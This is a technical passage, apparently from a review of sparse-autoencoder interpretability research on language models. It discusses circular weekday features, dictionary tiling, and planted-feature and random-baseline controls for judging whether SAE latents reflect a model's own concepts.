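$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

as the latitude and longitude of places roughly are. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

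Real activations rarely fit these conditions exactly, so the team used two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part helps predict the other. The mixture index is the largest share of examples that fit in a thin band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. When the team combined the two scores, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. When the scores were combined another way, months ranked only 105th.

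Under the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle would count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the examples. Whether the days are irreducible therefore depends partly on whether the model also uses the space between the points.

### Seven thresholds and one circle

Suppose that the days lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and that a latent for Monday has the encoder direction (1, 0) and a bias of −0.8:

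| Day | Position | Pre-activation | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.20 | yes |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | −0.18 | no |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −1.02 | no |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −1.70 | no |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −1.70 | no |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −1.02 | no |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.18 | no |

The latent separates Monday from the other days perfectly, and rotating its direction gives an equally good latent for any other day. A single threshold can also isolate the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. No single threshold can isolate "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" in this plane, because the convex hull of those three days overlaps that of the other four.

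The seven latents' activations don't show the order of the days. Each day activates one latent at 0.20 and leaves the other six at zero, so Monday's activations differ from Tuesday's exactly as much as from Thursday's. A single latent's pre-activation doesn't give the order either. It rises and then falls around the circle, so Tuesday and Sunday have the same value in the table. Turning the latent's direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but sorting the days by value then gives Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

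The order lies in the angles between the latents' directions. The dot product is 0.62 for days next to each other, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. A model that can use these angles can add two days to any day with the same rotation:

$$x' = -0.22x - 0.97y, \qquad y' = 0.97x - 0.22y.$$

Moving two days forward around the circle takes Monday to Wednesday and Friday to Sunday. Someone who labels the seven latents one by one would get every label right and still miss the circular structure that makes this calculation possible. Each value of a concept can therefore be perfectly separable even when a list of single latents does not describe how the model represents the concept.

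### Two days from Monday

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of starting day and a delay of one to seven days. They ran a similar test with months of the year.

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

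GPT-2 has the circles but does little better than guessing, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it. The scores for days vary between experiments. With almost the same 49 prompts, *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 86 per cent for a Llama model and 59 per cent for a Mistral model.

The team then changed the model's internal representation of the day. They took the activation vectors at the word for the starting day, reduced them to their five main directions of variation, and fitted a linear map from these to the circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model then gave the answer for Thursday, the plane had to contain enough information about the day to produce that answer.

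In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five main directions. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

A plane taken from the SAE's cluster worked nearly as well as the fitted circle. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.01 points with the SAE's plane and 2.58 with the fitted circle. When the team applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. The SAE's plane therefore carried over between layers better than a probe trained for the task, although no single latent contained it.

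These edits show that the plane encodes which day it is. They are weaker evidence that the model adds days by rotating the circle, because a lookup table that read the day from the plane would respond to the edits in the same way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites *Arithmetic in the wild: Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts* (Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

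### A wider meaning of "linear"

Whether the circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In a reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had treated two claims as one. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second, which they consider much more important, is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the model combines features by adding them and makes a feature more intense by scaling it.

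A circle can meet both requirements. If $u(\theta)$ is the point at angle $\theta$ and $r$ is the feature's strength, the activation vector is

$$x = r\,u(\theta) + \text{other features}.$$

Each angle defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays the same and only the strength changes. Someone can still detect Monday by looking along its ray, so the evidence from linear probes and steering still counts. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and say they dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

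The wider definition keeps the hypothesis viable but weakens the single-latent claim. Infinitely many rays run from the center of a circle to its edge, and there is no reason to pick one of them as the feature. An SAE with seven latents for the days and another with thirty latents for narrower arcs could both be accurate, so one could not infer how many features the model has from the number of latents.

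### A ring or seven spokes

Olah and Jermyn proposed testing whether such a feature is continuous by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence that it is. Engels and colleagues had already found something similar in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lay closer to Monday and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with 22 clock times for each day. The time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as the time did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference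 between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the circle.

Prompts that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps between days either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved activations along one day's spoke towards the centre instead of around the circle. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven separate clusters.

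The team also moved activations around the circle at layer 2. Later layers changed little near each day and a lot between days, so the response came in steps. Earlier work had found a smooth response, but at layer 28, where the model has little computation left. The steps are less conclusive than the time-of-day result, because the scores for the weekday words explain part of the pattern and nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive than others.

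If the days are seven discrete states, one latent for each suits them fairly well, and they are close to a mixture as Engels and colleagues define it. But the circular arrangement is real, and separate latents leave it out. The result is also weak evidence about colour or temperature, which have natural intermediate values.

### How a dictionary tiles a curve

Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread evenly around a circle. With ten latents instead of two, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each point. Researchers call this tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how tiling affects large dictionaries. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which a feature's values lie.

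The L1 penalty rewards tiling. With latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), needs a total activation of 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it needs only 1. For $n$ evenly spaced latents and an ideal encoder that reconstructs each point from its two nearest neighbours, the average total is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect each time, so the extra latents only make the code cheaper.

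A large SAE might therefore keep adding latents to common curves instead of learning rarer features. Suppose that the $i$th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. Michaud and colleagues show that if $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents discovers grows only as

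$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off features. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because it used nearly all its other latents to represent the manifold.

The team could not determine whether this happens in real SAEs. When they let the strength of the artificial features vary, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. They consider this result the strongest argument that the problem may not arise in practice. Extensive tiling should also produce tightly packed decoder directions, but they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

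The encoder probably causes the early plateau. In a plane, a latent whose boundary passes through the origin is active for half of all angles. Moving the boundary outwards narrows the arc but loses the weaker examples. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with unlimited latents and an ideal encoder, the best dictionary can give every ray its own latent, so the loss itself still favours tiling. Real circles may avoid the encoder's problem. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found a third dimension that tracked the strength of the feature, so the days lie on a cone. If an activation is $(r, r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$, with Monday at $\theta = 0$, the encoder direction (−0.8, 1, 0) gives $r(\cos\theta - 0.8)$. This is positive only within 37 degrees of Monday, so a single flat boundary can select that arc at every feature strength.

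Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and fires all along it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own piece. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents cover the manifold, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

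SAEs of five designs, including ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, mostly showed dilution. They used many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, with different latents covering different days of the week. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Labeling a last-digit latent "years ending in 7" would be accurate but wouldn't show that the years form a timeline.

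Bhalla and colleagues also suggest why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Latents that cover distant parts of a curve can have very different decoder directions, so grouping latents by direction may split them up. For days, colours and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by looking at which latents tended to fire together and which tended not to. With this method, they also found a manifold that nobody had labelled, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

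### Two latents for one axis

A one-dimensional feature can also take two latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, and the two latents in a pair represent opposite sides of one axis. To measure this, the team multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. A perfectly opposed pair scores 1, since both similarities are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent.

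Researchers had suspected that such dense latents were accidents of training. The team removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25. A new SAE trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

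In Dorrell's explanation, the pairs arise because a latent's activation cannot be negative. One latent can therefore only move a value in one direction from a fixed starting point, the decoder's bias. With a very small L1 penalty, the best starting point is the median, which minimises the average distance to the values. If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the minimum is the median and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the best SAE uses two opposed latents. The pairs disappear when an SAE allows negative activations.

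Some of the dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. The hardest to label seem to change meaning with the text. One pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team steered the model with 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which side of the pair the output matched. The judge answered "unclear" 2 to 5 per cent of the time when it had examples from the same text to compare against, and 53 to 80 per cent of the time when the examples came from other texts. Such a pair may mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label would be right.

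An axis in the model need not appear as an opposed pair, however. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single axis $v$ perfectly. For positive values, take two latents with the decoder directions

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. If both fire equally, the parts along $u$ cancel out, whatever the angle $\theta$. Each latent can therefore point almost entirely away from the axis. An L1 penalty would discourage this, because the total activation grows as $1/\cos\theta$, but TopK limits only the number of active latents.

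### What the reconstruction leaves out

If a model stores some information in a form that no sum of a few directions can express, it should end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation vector,

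$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx,$$

on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the part that $B$ predicts the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error.

Making the SAEs wider reduced the linear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given L0, which suggests that widening the dictionary will not remove it. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. When the team trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The team concludes that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than the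 linear error does.

This does not show that the model has nonlinear features, because an SAE can produce nonlinear error from perfectly linear ones. For example, suppose a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 represents one feature. The error is 0 when the feature's strength is 0, 0.5 when the strength is 0.5 because the latent is inactive, and 0 again when the strength is 2 because the reconstruction is perfect. No linear function of the strength gives these three values. However, a better method of choosing the active latents left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so the encoder's mistakes probably account for only a small part of it.

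An SAE's error also depends on its training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same analysis to SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had less error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, but a larger share of their error was nonlinear. Gemma Scope's error still contained linear structure that an SAE could have learned, so the variance that a general-purpose SAE leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how much of the model is nonlinear.

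## Controls: planted features and randomised dictionaries

A labelled probe can show whether a missing concept is due to the model or the SAE, but only for one concept at a time, and nobody has a list of all the directions a language model uses. Some researchers therefore generate artificial activations from directions they chose, so they know exactly what an SAE should find. Good scores on real models can also mislead, because the test may be easy. To check this, researchers replace part of the SAE or the model with random numbers and see how far the score falls.

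### How to plant features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector, and each activation vector is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed vector. The linear representation hypothesis therefore holds by construction.

A program decides which features are active in each vector. The most common feature has a base frequency of 40 per cent and the rarest 0.05 per cent, and the features are weakly correlated. 10,880 of them belong to 128 family trees, which imitate relations such as animal, dog and golden retriever. The program switches off any feature whose parent is inactive and keeps at most one feature from each group of siblings. It then draws a strength for each active feature, typically around 4 or 5, and adds the scaled features together to make the vector.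 On average, 34 features are active at once. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be equally crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To compute an F1 score, they treated each latent as a detector of the planted feature closest to its decoder direction. To compute a direction score, they paired latents with planted features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

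### Separable features that SAEs detect poorly

No SAE design came close to a perfect F1. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88 at their peak, and the best direction score, although they explained relatively little variance. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor F1 and direction scores. The same pattern held in a version with deeper family trees, where ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did poorly on every measure.

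Linear probes did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 and an AUC of 0.9999 on the 4,096 most common features. The features are thus almost perfectly linearly separable, and the activations contain the information the latents miss. But some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. A higher threshold might have removed some of the latents' false positives.

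The narrow dictionary also encourages hedging, the mixing of correlated features in one latent. Suppose a latent fires whenever a parent feature is active, and exactly one of the parent's four children is always active as well, each a quarter of the time. If no child has its own latent and every strength is 1, the best decoder direction is

$$d_{\text{parent}} + \tfrac14\,(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4).$$

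With perpendicular features, this mixture lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.75, but its cosine similarity with the parent's direction is only 0.89. An SAE that represented the parent perfectly would have a higher loss.

Explained variance can rise while the latents get worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. When fewer dimensions crowded the features together, most SAEs explained less variance, as expected. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their F1 and direction scores fell. They had apparently learned to use accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

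Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, since the hypothesis is true of their data. This is a good reason not to treat a poor latent as evidence against linear features, but it doesn't show that real models resemble the artificial data. The number of features, their correlations and the shape of their hierarchies are all guesses, and the data contain no circles or curves.

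### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues removed the mismatch in width by planting 3,200 features and giving each SAE 3,200 latents. The features lay in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and each SAE had an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. They tested one setting where all features were equally common and another where frequencies ranged from about 6 per cent to three in a million.

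| | All features equally common | Frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 67% | 71% |
| Features recovered by JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 (7%) |
| Features recovered by BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 (9%) |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

Matryoshka SAEs, the fourth design, did about as badly as JumpReLU and BatchTopK when the frequencies varied.

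The recovered features are nearly all common ones, which helps explain how the SAE could recover only 9 per cent of the features yet explain 71 per cent of the variance. In this frequency distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. An SAE could therefore miss most of the features and still describe most of what happens in a typical activation vector, though this doesn't help somebody looking for a rare concept.

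Frequency cannot explain the result when all features are equally common, but features are also hard to detect in that setting. Each active feature adds noise of about 0.1 to a reading along another feature's direction, so 20 of them add about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to a signal of about 1. With this noise, and with each feature active in only 0.6 per cent of vectors, even a ReLU latent pointing exactly along its feature would have an F1 of only about a third at the best threshold. The same calculation for *SynthSAEBench* gives noise of about 0.21, which helps explain why probes work so well there.

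TopK's success shows that the directions can be learned from these data, so JumpReLU and BatchTopK failed because of their training. BatchTopK's failure is surprising because it differs from TopK mainly in letting the number of active latents vary between vectors. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simple data, since it did not appear in their experiments on real activations.

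They also ran the four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. For each planted feature, they took the cosine similarity with the closest latent, then averaged over the features:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
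| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs come last here but first in the results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK. Rankings can differ even when the true features are known, and this difference may come from the scoring. An average over latents can be high for an SAE that represents only some features well, while an average over features also counts those that have no good latent. Matryoshka training favours common and general features, so Matryoshka SAEs could score well on the first average and badly on the second.

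### Freezing parts of the dictionary

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random variants. The *frozen decoder* SAE keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values and trains everything else. The *soft-frozen decoder* SAE lets each decoder direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The *frozen encoder* SAE keeps its encoder directions random and trains the thresholds and the decoder.

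Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. One-latent probing is k-sparse probing with $k = 1$. Here it was used to detect concepts such as a profession, a language or a news topic, and guessing would be right half the time. Causal editing replaced some latents' values on a word such as "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

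These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic labels also worked almost as well for the soft-frozen SAE as for the trained one, with average scores of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. The frozen encoder did worse, but about 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7. Some labels for latents in the frozen SAEs sound quite abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

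The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did well on probing and much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on editing and much worse on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance. The gaps in probing are still small for a method that is supposed to find the model's own concepts.

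An edit that changes nothing also averages 0.5 on the editing test, because it scores 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. One frozen SAE on a Llama layer explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527, so the editing test barely distinguishes the two on that layer.

### A random decoder is not a random detector

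Whether a latent separates a concept depends on its encoder. Two of the three baselines still train the encoder freely, so training determines when their latents fire, and only the latents' contribution to the reconstruction is wholly or partly random. These baselines' probing scores are therefore weak evidence of how well random directions detect concepts.

Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction. He also made an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold to match the original's L0.

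| Test | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no measurable effect on probing or labels, since neither test uses the decoder. Causal editing does use it, and its score fell sharply. The entirely random SAE did clearly worse on all three tests, so the tests can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. Still, the random SAE's score of 0.744 is high for an SAE that has learned nothing. A reader who saw it without the comparison might think the SAE had found the concepts, though not very well.

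The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines to the separability question. It scored 0.638 on one-latent probing, about 14 points above guessing, compared with 22 for the trained SAE. Random encoder directions thus provide more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to the trained SAE overall, so much depends on how random it really is. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $t$ a direction that training would like it to have. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. If they are exactly perpendicular, the latent can move to

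$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t.$$

This vector has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the random start, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the target. A similarity of 0.6 is about 29 times the typical value for unrelated directions, and it falls within the range of averages, 0.56 to 0.79, for fully trained SAEs on the artificial data in Chanin's audit. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align substantially with its target.

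Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the SAE's 73,728 latents is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the SAE is unlikely to align with features "beyond chance initialization". But the calculation only covers whether a latent can point exactly at the feature. Each latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with its own target.

The team also tried stricter limits, which make it possible to see how much this freedom matters. The second column below gives the highest similarity a latent can reach with a target perpendicular to its starting direction:

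| Minimum similarity with the random start | Possible similarity with the target | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The last row shows results for a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the earlier table had an advantage because its random directions followed the overall spread of the real activations.

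Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores change as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95. There is a bigger change in the last step, when the decoder can no longer adjust at all. Explained variance falls from 0.691 to 0.430 and editing from 0.681 to 0.562. Small learned adjustments to the directions, rather than the random directions themselves, seem to account for much of this performance. Probing does not fall in that step, which is expected because it depends only on the encoder.

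The team chose the limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After a tenth of its training, the SAE explained 82 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and many of its decoder directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. A soft-frozen SAE may therefore be more like one that stopped training early than like a random dictionary. This supports the team's suspicion that SAEs achieve good reconstructions before they find the right directions, but it also makes the soft-frozen SAE a poor example of an SAE that has learned nothing.

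In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) removed single latents and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The trained SAE's advantage on this measure depended heavily on the baseline. It was a factor of 2.1 over an untrained SAE but only 1.19 over a soft-frozen one.

Noël also trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, two of them soft-frozen, and compared the effects of corresponding latents. Researchers normally measure a latent's effect by removing it at the token where it fires most strongly, but this token can differ between SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, differences between the six SAEs in the effects of corresponding latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in the measured effects. When Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens, this share fell to about zero. Soft-freezing therefore hardly changed which latents had the largest effects,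 although all six SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens and may have stayed close to their shared starting weights.

Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are "a critique of current evaluation methodology" and not a verdict against SAEs in general. The February 2026 abstract had gone further, concluding that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The experiments on real activations better support the narrower claim, because a test that gives similar scores to a trained SAE and a partly random one cannot show whether the trained SAE found the model's features. The team recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train all three baselines and report the gap between the new design and each baseline on every test.

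### Why wide dictionaries match concepts by chance

A random direction can detect a concept because it only has to be slightly aligned with the concept's direction. A researcher who searches a wide dictionary can pick the random direction that is most closely aligned.

Suppose that examples and non-examples of a concept form two equally large groups with bell-shaped spreads, and that their averages are $g$ standard deviations apart along the best direction. If the spread is the same in every direction, a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ with the best one sees a gap of $\rho g$. With a threshold halfway between the averages, it is right with probability

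$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho g}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To be right 69 per cent of the time, it needs a gap of one standard deviation.

A random latent can detect a concept fairly well even when the concept is not especially easy to separate. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.09 with any given target. For a latent along that direction to be right 69 per cent of the time, texts with and without the concept would have to be 11 standard deviations apart. But the texts in a test set often differ mainly along far fewer dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the best similarity would be about 0.4, and a gap of 2.5 standard deviations would be enough for the same accuracy. At that gap, a probe along the direction that best separates the two groups would be right 89 per cent of the time.

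The best similarity depends more on the number of dimensions than on the dictionary's width. With 100 dimensions, increasing the width from 73,728 random latents to a million raises the best similarity only from 0.40 to 0.45, and a dictionary of 100 random latents would still reach 0.23.

A latent chosen from a random dictionary because it matches a concept also works on held-out examples, since it does correlate with the concept, unlike a fit to coin-toss labels on a small sample, which disappears on new examples. A researcher can only detect such a chance match by running the same search on a random dictionary of the same width. The claim that a single trained latent represents the concept is credible to the extent that it outperforms the best random one.

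A feature that matches a concept by chance can still detect it, though only moderately well. Such a match is weak evidence that the concept is at least partly linearly separable, since a flat boundary in a random direction already does better than guessing. It cannot support the further claim that the SAE found a direction the model dedicates to the concept.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

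Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various layers. Besides the ordinary trained model, they used

- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones;
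- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) left in place;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A language model labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably better than the randomised one. The small-model result fits the findings of Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a scrambled one.

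It may seem odd that anything in a random network could be interpretable. But a random network still receives real text, and in all the versions except the control, each token always starts with the same vector. Suppose the inputs to a layer are already sums of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds the strengths. If the layer multiplies them by a random matrix $W$, the result is

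$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The strengths are the same, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can therefore find features of the text that the model did not compute. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make activations easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs are noise. They could not tell which of the two effects explains their results on transformers.

A latent for the word "file" in a random network may well be labelled correctly and separate that word from all others, so these results don't count against linear separability. But they show that a high average label score is no evidence that a model has learned abstract concepts, because an SAE can score highly by detecting individual tokens.

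To check for this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Entropy therefore revealed a difference between the trained and randomised models that the label scores do not measure. But high entropy is not enough to show that a latent is abstract, because the control's latents also had high entropy and were close to meaningless. An abstract latent should both fire on many different tokens and have a label that predicts when it fires.

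A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accept Heap and colleagues' results but think the labelling method partly explains them. This objection is compatible with the paper's conclusion, since the authors say they are not claiming that SAEs learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

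Retraining the SAE from a different random start is another way to tell the two apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but their latents did not reappear in other training runs.

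## Retrained dictionaries: whether the same latents return

An SAE starts training from random weights that are independent of the language model. If latents are the model's own units, they should reappear in an SAE trained from another seed, in a wider SAE, and in one trained on other text where the same concepts are common. A latent that appears in only one run may still separate a concept, but it is poor evidence that the model has a variable for that concept.

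*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a strict version of this requirement. It defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data always produce nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

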